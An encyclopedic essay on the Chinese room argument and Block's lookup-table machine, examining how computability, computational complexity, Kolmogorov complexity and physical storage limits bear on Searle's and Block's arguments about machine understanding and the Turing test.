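# Computational complexity, lookup tables and compression in the Chinese room argument

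## Searle's room, Block's lookup table, and the difference between computable and feasible

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the idea that a computer could understand a language simply by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) devised it and published it in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, along with comments from 27 researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's count of well over a hundred articles on it by the mid-1990s.

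In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Many readers imagine those rules as a phrase book that lists a reply to everything anyone might say. Such a book would be far too big to exist. Critics disagree about whether this ruins the argument or makes no difference, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from confusing Searle's room with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981.

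### Searle's room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) uses the Chinese room argument against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. His main example was a set of story-understanding programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer that he did not eat it, even though this is not directly stated in the story, because it had a general description, or "script", of what goes on in restaurants.

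Searle imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing that looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back. He can follow the rules by looking at the shapes alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call what he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

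Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs the program. The man has the program, the inputs and the correct outputs, but he does not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that having the program is not sufficient for understanding, and that a computer running it does not understand Chinese either, since it has nothing the man lacks.

When Searle states one of the objections, he equips the room with a ledger of rules, "data banks" of Chinese symbols, and a lot of scratch paper for calculations. He does not describe a list of finished replies. Someone who only looked up replies would need little scratch paper, except to note the conversation so far. In a 1999 restatement quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, boxes of symbols are the database and a book of instructions is the program. The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand is older than the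 room. In 1948 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a list of plain steps that somebody could follow without knowing the game.

One remark in Searle's 1980 paper may have encouraged the phrase-book picture. He writes that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", which sounds like a two-column table. But he means the argument to hold for "any formal program you like". He names among its targets ELIZA, an early conversation program that worked on keywords, and any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A program that only looks up replies is an untypical example of the programs he covers.

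### The machine that only looks things up

The lookup-table machine came from a different dispute, over what is now called the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine passes if judges cannot reliably identify it.

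Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a difficulty with Turing's criterion in a book they edited. Jack Copeland quotes the passage in an introduction to Turing's paper. They wrote that one could, in principle, design a machine that stores a response to every possible input, where the input includes everything that has happened so far. The machine would merely look up its response in a "dictionary". With a suitable dictionary it would satisfy Turing's criterion, but this is not what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

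Block sketched a lookup-table machine in 1978 and gave the full version in 1981. Philosophers usually credit the machine to him and often call it Blockhead. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from a test with a time limit, say an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the set of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large and clever team picks out the conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team would probably have to give them a definite personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

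The team records the chosen conversations on tape, and the machine does nothing but search the tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

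The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a small example. The judge opens with "It's so sunny today", and the machine types the reply stored with that line, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge replies, "Yes, I lied." The machine then looks up the whole conversation so far and types the reply stored with it, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The joke depends on the earlier lines, and most people would credit whoever made it with a little wit, but the machine has only matched a string of characters. If the judge had opened with "Looks like rain", the machine would have found a different row and typed "My garden can use it!"

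Block also describes the machine as a tree. Each remark the judge might make opens a branch, and the team attaches a single reply to it. Conversations that start the same way share a path until they diverge, which saves a great deal of storage. Block thinks the tree is no more intelligent than the list.

McDermott spells out the conditions the scheme needs to work. The test must have a fixed time limit, because without one no simple table would be enough. The judges must not compare notes, since every conversation uses the same table and the repetitions might give it away. The table must also store timings, not just words. Aunt Bertha ought to take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that typed both answers at the same speed would soon look suspicious.

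### What Block wanted to show, and what Searle did

Block argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is a matter of how a thing behaves or could behave. He first gives this view the strongest form he can, defining intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The older objections to behaviourism do little harm to this definition. They rely on cases such as people who hide pain they feel or act out pain they do not, but it is hard to see how anything could behave perfectly intelligently without being intelligent.

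The lookup-table machine is meant to have the capacity for sensible conversation without being intelligent. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any cleverness in its replies, such as a good pun, belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He concludes that sensible behaviour, actual and potential, is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He calls this thesis psychologism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that philosophers often present the machine, known as Blockhead, as a knockdown objection to the test.

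Searle's argument applies to every program, while Block's applies only to one crude way of producing replies. On Block's account, a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, and so could Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours. A year before Block's paper came out, Searle warned readers against drawing a moral like Block's. He wrote that his point was that no purely formal principles would suffice, whichever ones the programmer chose, and not simply that two machines can match in input and output while working on different principles. Block rejects so sweeping a conclusion. He holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that others are not because the causal relations among their internal states do not mirror those among ours.

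The two examples are easy to confuse. Block himself remarks that a person could respond intelligently in Chinese by memorising responses while understanding only English, which is more or less Searle's room with a table for a rulebook. The difference matters for objections about size. If the table is too large to exist, Block has to explain why that does not undermine his argument, but it is a problem for Searle's room only if the rulebook has to be a table.

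### Computable and feasible

Block's lookup table could not exist because it would need more storage than the universe could provide, but it is still computable. A task is *computable* if some program would complete it correctly, given unlimited time and storage. It is *feasible* if some program would complete it with an amount of time and storage that somebody could supply. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) compares reading a 400-page book, which is feasible, with reading every possible 400-page book, which is computable but not feasible.

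The theory of what is computable dates from the 1930s. From the 1960s on, as computers spread, researchers found that almost everything they wanted to compute was computable, and many turned to *computational complexity*, the study of how the time or storage a task needs grows with the size of the task. The distinction they care about most is between polynomial and exponential growth. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, multiplies the time or storage by a fixed factor each time *n* increases by one.

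| *n* | *n*² | *n*³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At *n* = 10, *n*³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal. At *n* = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to complete *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years to complete 2ⁿ.

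A lookup table for conversation grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge may type only "yes" or "no", there are 2 possible histories after one turn, 4 after two, and 1,024 after ten. The machine's replies don't add to the count, because in the tree version the judge's lines determine them. A table covering every stage of a ten-turn conversation therefore needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and one for twenty turns needs more than two million. A real judge can say far more than two things, so a realistic table would grow much faster.

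Treating polynomial-time methods as practical and exponential-time ones as impractical is a rule of thumb. As Aaronson concedes, a method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Theorists keep the rule because it has so often proved right.

### Aaronson's finite-table argument

Unlike Block and Searle, Aaronson uses the lookup table to ask whether there could be some mathematical reason why no computer will ever pass the Turing test.

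People conclude that someone else is conscious after a short acquaintance, perhaps a few seconds. So there is a finite limit on how much information two people exchange before one of them reaches that verdict, and Aaronson generously sets it at 10²⁰ bits. A conversation within the limit is a string of at most 10²⁰ zeros and ones, and there are fewer than 2 raised to the power 10²⁰ + 1 such strings. A table could list them all, along with the action that a particular person B would take after each one. Most rows would be gibberish, but the table would be finite, so a program could store it as data. That program would get B's side of every conversation within the limit right, so the function from a conversation history to B's next action is computable. Computability theory therefore does not rule out a computer passing the test.

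The argument does not show how to fill in the table, and it does not need to, because a function is computable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could find it. The argument also does not depend on B's mind working like a computer. Even if B thought in some way that no program captures, a list of what B would type in each case would still be finite.

This is a problem for the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Penrose recognized the problem and answered that a computer might produce the right outputs by chance, against enormous odds and without any understanding. Aaronson considers this a retreat, because Penrose had promised a test that people pass and machines fail but then appeals to what goes on inside the machine.

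Anyone who still thinks that no machine could pass the test has to argue from limits on resources. Aaronson says they would need to claim that any program that passes must be exponentially inefficient in the length of the test, whether in time, memory or program length. The lookup table would then be about the best anyone could do. He knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and sees little hope of proving it even if it is true, since theorists cannot yet prove much tidier conjectures such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve). Language models in everyday use now hold long, sensible conversations on existing hardware, which counts heavily against the claim.

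None of this affects Searle's argument, because he grants that the program exists and that its answers are perfect. Aaronson calls this the "metaphysical route", which concedes that the program passes every test of behaviour but denies that passing is enough. Philosophers who take this route care less about what is feasible than about what is possible, and they use "possible" in two senses. Something is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction, and *physically possible* if the laws of nature allow it. Block maintains that his machine need only be logically possible.

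### The length of the shortest program

A table can be measured by its number of rows or by how short a program could produce it. The *description length* of a program is the number of bits needed to write down the program and its stored data. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string or a table, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This measure does not include the time or memory the program uses, which is why Aaronson treats the subject as separate from computational complexity.

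The instruction "write 01 500,000 times" is about two dozen characters long and produces a string of a million digits. If a string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin as 1s and 0s, almost certainly no short program produces it, and one can do little better than a program that contains the whole string and prints it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

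A short program can have an enormous output. The instruction "write down every string of 1,000 bits" is short, but no computer will ever finish carrying it out. A short rule can also generate a huge table of replies. Suppose a machine answers every message by typing it backwards. A table of its replies to messages of exactly twenty letters would need 26²⁰ rows, about 2 × 10²⁸, but a one-line rule fills in all of them. Most tables of that size have no such rule, for the same reason that most strings of coin tosses have no short program. We can't tell from the number of rows alone whether Aunt Bertha's table is closer to the reversing machine's table or to a string of coin tosses.

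## How large the lookup table would have to be

Estimates of the number of rows in a table like Aunt Bertha's range from 10⁴⁰⁰ to 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. No table of either size could exist. The estimates differ so much because authors make different assumptions about how long the conversation lasts and what the judge may type.

### Counting the conversations

Block raised the size of his machine as an objection to his own argument. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense, and that an hour's test would take about 100 sentences. A list of all the conversations would then hold (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

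That figure is for the list. In the tree, only the judge's lines count, so if the judge types half of the hundred sentences, the total falls to 10⁷⁵⁰. But a judge trying to expose a machine might well type a grammatical sentence that means nothing. Aunt Bertha would reply to it, so the tree needs a branch for that sentence too. If each of the judge's fifty lines can be any of the 10³⁰ grammatical sentences, the total rises back to 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

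McDermott first counts the messages a judge could type in a single turn. If a message can have up to 500 characters, each chosen from 95 (the visible ones on a keyboard, plus the space), there are 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸, possible messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish. He therefore limits the judge to 85 words from a list of the 10,000 most common, plus up to 40 characters of invented words, such as names, and 10 punctuation marks. This leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages, by what he calls an extremely crude estimate.

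That is already too many, and it covers only the first turn. McDermott compares the number with the volume of the observable universe, about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes. A Planck volume is a cube with sides of one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down. For an interview of 50 exchanges, he estimates that the whole tree has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. By his own numbers it should have about 10¹⁸³⁷⁶, because 50 times 367 is 18,350 and the factor of 3.3 in each turn adds 26 to the exponent. The published figure is too small by a factor of 10⁸⁷⁶, which makes no difference to his argument.

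*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers much shorter conversations, of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ of these. If each row holds a 100-word reply of about 1,300 bits, the table takes up about 10⁴⁰³ bits. If every Planck volume in the universe contained another universe the size of ours, all those universes together would have about 4 × 10³⁷⁰ Planck volumes, still too few to hold the table at one row per Planck volume.

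The three estimates are easier to compare if we divide each exponent by the number of words in the conversation. This gives the number of powers of ten that each extra word adds to the table.

| Estimate | Words counted | Powers of ten per word | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 2,000, from both speakers | 0.75 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| McDermott (arithmetic corrected) | 4,250, from the judge only | 4.3 | 10¹⁸³⁷⁶ |
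| Choi | 100 | 4 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

Each word multiplies the size of the table by nearly the same factor in McDermott's and Choi's estimates, because both let any common word follow any other, even ungrammatically. Choi's table is smaller because the conversation is about forty times shorter. Block's table grows more slowly with each word because he counts only sentences that make sense. If he had kept all of Miller's grammatical sentences, each word would have added 1.5 powers of ten, or about 5 bits. McDermott's word count is also rather high for an hour, since his judge would have to type more than 70 words a minute without stopping to read a reply.

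All of these figures are for whole conversations. A phrase book that listed one reply for each sentence, regardless of what came before, would be far smaller. With Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences and a reply of ordinary length for each, it would take up roughly a hundred petabytes of plain text, which a large data centre could store. But it could not answer a question that refers to earlier parts of the conversation. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, give the example "Do you remember what my first question was?" A table can answer this correctly only if it has a separate row for every conversation in which the judge might ask it. Somebody could therefore perhaps build the phrase book that many readers imagine in Searle's room, but it would fail the test, and a table that could pass would be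 too large to build.

### How much the universe could store

The computer scientist Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, asked the reverse question of how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. To answer it, he needed a limit on how much information the universe can hold.

Shieber's first estimate allows one bit for each Planck volume, because storing a bit in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives about 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any given place since the Big Bang has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

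Even 10¹⁸⁴ is far too high. According to the holographic principle, which comes from theoretical work on gravity and quantum mechanics, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. A large region filled with one bit per Planck volume would contain so much energy that it would collapse. For the universe, the surface limit is about 10¹²⁰ bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd reached the same number by counting the distinct quantum states available to the universe, and only 10⁹⁰ when he left out the states of gravity. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006) gives a shorter version of the argument that starts from 10¹²⁰ and still rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

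Block suggested that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit in a space the size of a human head, with creatures the size of electrons doing the recording. Shieber replies that the surface limit holds however finely matter divides. The limit comes from theory and nobody has tested it directly, so Shieber's reply isn't conclusive, but Block's suggestion would now require physicists to be wrong about something they have good reasons to believe.

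### The longest test a table could pass

A table that covers every conversation of a given length needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation. Shieber estimated in 2007 that a store of 10²⁰⁰ bits can therefore cover conversations that carry about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits of information, which he rounds to 670. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per character. That is much less than the space a character takes up on a disk, because a reader who knows English can often guess the next letter. At about five bits per word, 670 bits is roughly 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate.

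Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, replaced this with a more careful calculation and published a worksheet alongside it as a supplement. The formula is

*t* = log₂(*a r*³) / (*k b*)

- *t* is the longest time, in seconds, that the table can cover.
- *r* is the radius of the store, in light-seconds (the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 kilometres).
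- *a* is the storage density. It includes the factor 4π/3 from the volume of a sphere, so that *a r*³ is the total number of bits in the store.
- *b* is the rate at which conversation carries information. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, it is 16.7 bits a second.
- *k* is the number of one-way trips that signals must make between the judge and the far edge of the store.

To derive it, we first ignore the signals and set *k* to 1. A conversation lasting *t* seconds carries *bt* bits, so there are about 2ᵇᵗ different conversations of that length. The table fits if 2ᵇᵗ is no more than *a r*³. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by *b* gives the longest possible *t*.

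Shieber takes the radius of the universe to be half its age in light-years, about 6.9 billion light-years or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds. At one bit per Planck volume, a store that size would hold nearly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and dividing by 16.7 bits per second gives 36.6 seconds.

A store that size would be useless, since a signal from its edge would take billions of years to arrive. If the test lasts about 36.5 seconds, only storage within 36.5 light-seconds of the judge can affect it. Shieber puts that radius into the formula and gets 27.2 seconds. Only storage within 27.2 light-seconds then counts, so he repeats the calculation, and the answer settles at 27.1 seconds. A bigger store would not help, because by the time a signal had crossed it, the number of possible conversations would have outgrown the added space.

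This step also makes the limit independent of the age of the universe, which the 2007 estimate used. The 27-second limit depends only on the speed of light, the density of storage and the rate of speech.

A machine in a real conversation has to receive each remark and reply to it, so it needs more than one trip. For larger values of *k*, the formula gives the time available for each trip, and the whole test lasts *k* times as long. With two trips, which make one exchange, the largest useful radius is 13.5 light-seconds and the test lasts 26.9 seconds. With a hundred exchanges, the test still lasts 25.7 seconds, because making the store much smaller shortens the test only slightly. If capacity follows surface area, as the holographic principle requires, *r*² replaces *r*³ and the limit is about 18 seconds.

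| Store | Longest test | Words at 200 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 s | 122 |
| Largest useful size, one signal crossing | 27.1 s | 90 |
| The same, with capacity following surface area | 18.1 s | 60 |
| Size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 s | 84 |
| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 s | 77 |
| One-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 s | 19 |

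Only the bottom row assumes a storage density that engineers might hope to reach. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a ball of memory two miles across would hold a table covering 19 words, or two or three short questions.

In a blog post on the "blockhead" argument, Shieber said that the paper assumed only the laws of physics and showed that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. This conflates two results. The laws of physics alone give a limit of 18 to 27 seconds, and the limit of a few seconds also requires an assumption about storage technology.

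The supplement also contains a small error. It gives the number of Planck lengths in a metre as 1.616 × 10³⁵, but the Planck length is 1.616 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the right number is 1 divided by that, or 6.19 × 10³⁴. Shieber's figure is 2.6 times too large, and because the storage density depends on its cube, the density is 17.8 times too large. That adds about 4.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 17.8), or a quarter of a second at 16.7 bits a second. The 36.6 seconds should be 36.4, the 27.1 should be about 26.9, and the surface-area figure drops from 18.1 to 18.0. The 5.6 seconds doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the Planck length.

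### Why better storage hardly helps

An error of nearly eighteenfold in the density changes the answer by only a quarter of a second because the table grows so quickly with the length of the conversation. Each extra second adds 16.7 bits, which multiplies the number of possible conversations, and so the size of the table, by 2¹⁶·⁷, or about 100,000. In a universe ten times older, with a thousand times the volume, Shieber's first figure would rise from 36.6 to 37.2 seconds.

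The 2007 paper considers a much larger error in the estimate of the universe's capacity. If the true figure were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand powers of ten higher, the table would cover about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. The five minutes of questioning that Turing imagined would take about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ rows at Shieber's rate, which happens to be close to Block's figure for an hour. An hour of continuous speech would take about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows, not far from the size of McDermott's tree.

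Leaving conversations out of the table would barely increase the length of conversation it could cover. With the same storage, a table that covered only half of all conversations could handle ones a single bit, or 0.06 seconds, longer. A table that covered a thousandth of them could handle ones about 0.6 seconds longer, but it would fail almost every time. Shieber supposes that a judge picks test conversations at random and passes the machine if it handles at least three quarters of them. If the machine can handle fewer than half of all conversations, its chance of passing by luck is at most about 1 in 500 after 100 tests, and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000.

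### Which assumptions favour the table

Most of Shieber's assumptions favor the table. He allows each row a single bit, which is too little for a reply. Giving each row the 1,300 bits that Choi allows would reduce his 36.6 seconds by 0.6. He counts the time light takes to cross the store but not the time needed to search it. He also assumes that English carries one bit of information per character, although the published measurement he cites gives an upper bound of 1.75. At 1.75 bits, the 36.6 seconds would fall to about 21.

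The low rate of 5 bits per word reflects how predictable ordinary English is, so a table based on it has rows only for conversations that sound like ordinary English. A judge trying to expose a machine could type unrelated words. If the table has to allow for any of 10,000 words at every point, each word carries 13.3 bits, and the longest conversation the table can hold falls to about 14 seconds, even with the whole universe for storage.

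Both authors also ignore the rhythm of the judge's typing. McDermott imagines a judge who announces that one sentence will appear twice, once typed slowly and once quickly, and then asks which was which. A table that could answer would need a row for every possible timing of every message. McDermott thinks the increase would be "mind-boggling" and assumes that the machine receives each message in one piece.

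Two of Shieber's choices, however, make the table larger than it needs to be. He uses the speed of speech, but a Turing test is typed. He also counts the words of both speakers, though the tree needs only the judge's, perhaps half of the total. Suppose the judge types 40 words a minute and the machine's replies take up half the time. The 27-second limit then becomes about four and a half minutes, and the surface-area limit about three. Three minutes is not so far from Turing's five, so Shieber's conclusion that the bound is too short to be compatible with the very idea of a Turing test seems too strong for a short typed test run with a store built to the limits of physics.

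The result is safer to state in words, because the number of words a table can cover barely changes with typing speed. The best table that physics allows could cover a judge who types about 60 to 90 words, and one that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover about 20. No table could cover an hour-long test under any of these assumptions. Even a judge who typed 40 words a minute for only half of the hour would produce 1,200 words, and the table would need about 10¹⁸⁰⁰ rows.

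Block accepted that such a limit must exist. He wrote that at some test length, the machine might be so large that adding to it would make it collapse into a black hole. But he thought a machine might be able to talk like a person before reaching that size, and he suggested some ways to push the limit back. One was to hold the test in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. If that halved the information in each word, the universe-sized store would cover about 240 words instead of 120, still only a couple of minutes of talk. The other was to combine a smaller set of trees with conversational tricks like ELIZA's, but such a machine would no longer store a reply for every conversation.

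## The view that size and speed do not matter to Searle's and Block's arguments

Block suggested ways to shrink his machine, but he thought his argument would work even if nobody could ever build the table. Searle also thinks size makes no difference to his argument, but for an unrelated reason. He means it to cover even the most efficient program anyone could write.

### Why Searle's argument covers a program of any size

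The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

None of the steps is about the program's length or running time. Defenders of strong AI may choose any program, including the shortest and fastest, and Searle will say that he could follow that one too and understand nothing.

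Searle's chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) gives the reasoning behind this view. A program consists of steps such as printing a 0, erasing a 1 or moving one square to the left, and any hardware rich and stable enough to carry out the steps can run it. Making the program more efficient changes the number and order of the steps, but each one is still an operation on shapes. If such operations cannot give the symbols a meaning, as Searle believes, greater efficiency will not help.

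Searle applies the argument to at least one program that is nothing like a lookup table. Some of his critics imagined a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. It would be large, but no larger than a detailed description of one brain, so it would avoid the astronomical size that rules out Block's table. Searle replaces the simulated neurons with water pipes, and the man in the room opens and closes valves as the program directs. Searle finds it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the original room he could report that he himself didn't understand, but here he also needs the reader to agree that the pipes don't.

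Resource limits can still matter to step 2 of the argument, the claim that Searle *could* run the program. The philosopher Mark Sprevak has objected to the assumption that any system, Searle included, can run any program.

### Memorising the rulebook

Searle's best-known use of a person with impossible abilities is in his answer to the systems reply. Its defenders accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system does, which includes the man, the ledger of rules, the data banks and the scratch paper. In response, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and the data banks, does all the calculations in his head, and even works outdoors. The system then has no part outside him, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

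Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the story is about a restaurant and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only matches shapes according to rules written in English. His opponents credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding only because it gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough. If they were, he adds, all sorts of systems that nobody regards as minds would have mental states.

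Nobody could really memorise a program for fluent Chinese, but Searle sets this difficulty aside. In a June 1982 exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he gives the man "a super memory and a super intelligence". Dennett thought Searle had made his case look better than it was by playing down the size of the program. In 1980 Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with some "bits of paper". Dennett asked readers to picture instead a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like something that could have powers its parts lack.

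Dennett and his co-editor Douglas Hofstadter had misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". Searle protested that his program would obviously fill a very large number of them, but denied that the number mattered. In his view, a system as big as the Library of Congress would be no more able than the man to attach a meaning to a symbol.

If we already accept that following rules about shapes cannot produce meaning, the amount of paper is irrelevant, as Searle says. But he also uses the room to persuade people who don't accept this. It persuades them because they picture a man with some papers and see nothing that could understand Chinese. Dennett objects that they are picturing something far smaller than the program would have to be. This objection weakens the evidence that the whole system lacks understanding, though it gives us no reason to think that the system has it.

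Other critics of the memorisation reply don't rely on the program's size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Cole and, later, Block himself compared the memoriser to someone with multiple personalities. One person in his head speaks only English and the other only Chinese, so we can't infer anything about the second from the first one's ignorance of Chinese. Cole observes that if Searle were the memoriser and people asked him in Chinese how tall he was or what he'd had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be his, because his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. Cole's argument applies equally to short and long programs.

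### Block's reply that his machine need only be logically possible

Block's machine does need its table, so he has to answer the objection about size directly. His main reply is that behaviourists were analysing a concept. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to converse sensibly", a machine that could converse sensibly without being intelligent would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block says his machine is not a contradiction, because we can describe in detail how it works and see from the description that it isn't intelligent. He concludes that the analysis is wrong, whether or not the table would fit in the universe.

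A defender could say that the definition was never meant as an analysis of a concept. It might instead be an empirical hypothesis, but Block cannot see what evidence would bear on it, apart from some in linguistics. Or it might be a background principle, justified by helping psychologists to build successful theories. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to expect such help, and that the record of behaviourist psychology suggests the opposite.

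In a footnote Block takes on the weaker claim that the laws of nature guarantee that intelligence and the capacity for sensible conversation always go together. He sees three possible explanations for such a guarantee:

- The connection is itself one of the ultimate laws of nature. He thinks this is obviously wrong.
- Intelligence and the capacity are the same thing. Then nothing could have one without the other, whatever the laws of nature were, and his machine is a counterexample again.
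- Some underlying mechanism explains the connection. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and anything with that structure can converse sensibly. In that case, he says, intelligence is the structure and not the capacity.

The last possibility is the one that fits what we know about storage. If a table cannot cover an hour's conversation, that could be part of the reason only systems with a richer structure can hold such a conversation. Block can accept this without giving up his conclusion. Sensible conversation would be a very reliable sign of intelligence in our universe, but still not what intelligence consists in.

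Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might hold the tapes now looks unlikely, but he has another argument in case the definition is meant as a law of human psychology. The laws his machine breaks are laws of physics, which limit how much information fits into a space and how fast it can travel. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, physics would be different, but human psychology might not be. So there could be a world where people's minds work just as ours do and the machine exists. The definition would be false in that world, so it cannot be a law of human psychology.

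This fallback is weaker than the argument about concepts. Block assumes that the supposed law covers only human beings. Someone who proposed it as a law about all intelligent things, including machines, would answer that a world containing Block's machine has different psychological laws from ours. Block considers a related objection, that brute force would work far better in that world, so its laws of thought would differ from ours. He answers that only the laws about *simulating* thought would differ, since his machine doesn't think in any world. But this assumes his verdict on the machine, which a committed behaviourist would reject.

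### People cannot converse for ever either

Another objection is that Block's machine passes only because the programmers know in advance how long the test will last, and that a better test would end at a random moment. Block agrees that the machine needs an upper limit on the length of the test, but he points out that people do too. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. If intelligence required the ability to keep going for any length of time, people wouldn't be intelligent.

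The objector might say that people have an unlimited capacity in an idealised sense. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that our language mechanisms can handle sentences of any length, and that only limits such as distraction, finite memory and death stop us. Perhaps, under the same idealisation, a person could pass a test of any length, while the table would still run out. Block concedes this, but he replies that the idealisation has to describe language mechanisms connected to unlimited memory, with suitable motives and no interference from the emotions. That description distinguishes the parts of a mind and how they interact, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do.

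If the objector idealises away only ageing and illness, the result depends on facts about memory that nobody knew in 1981. Perhaps people cannot erase long-term memories, so that someone who lived long enough would run out of memory and lose the ability to converse. Block doesn't think such people would be any less intelligent before that happened. If people do forget, and human memory holds no more than, say, two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could join the ends of the tapes into thousand-year loops, and no human judge would notice the repetition. Or they could keep extending the strings during the test, reusing old tape. They would never see what the judge types, so the machine would still be producing the answers.

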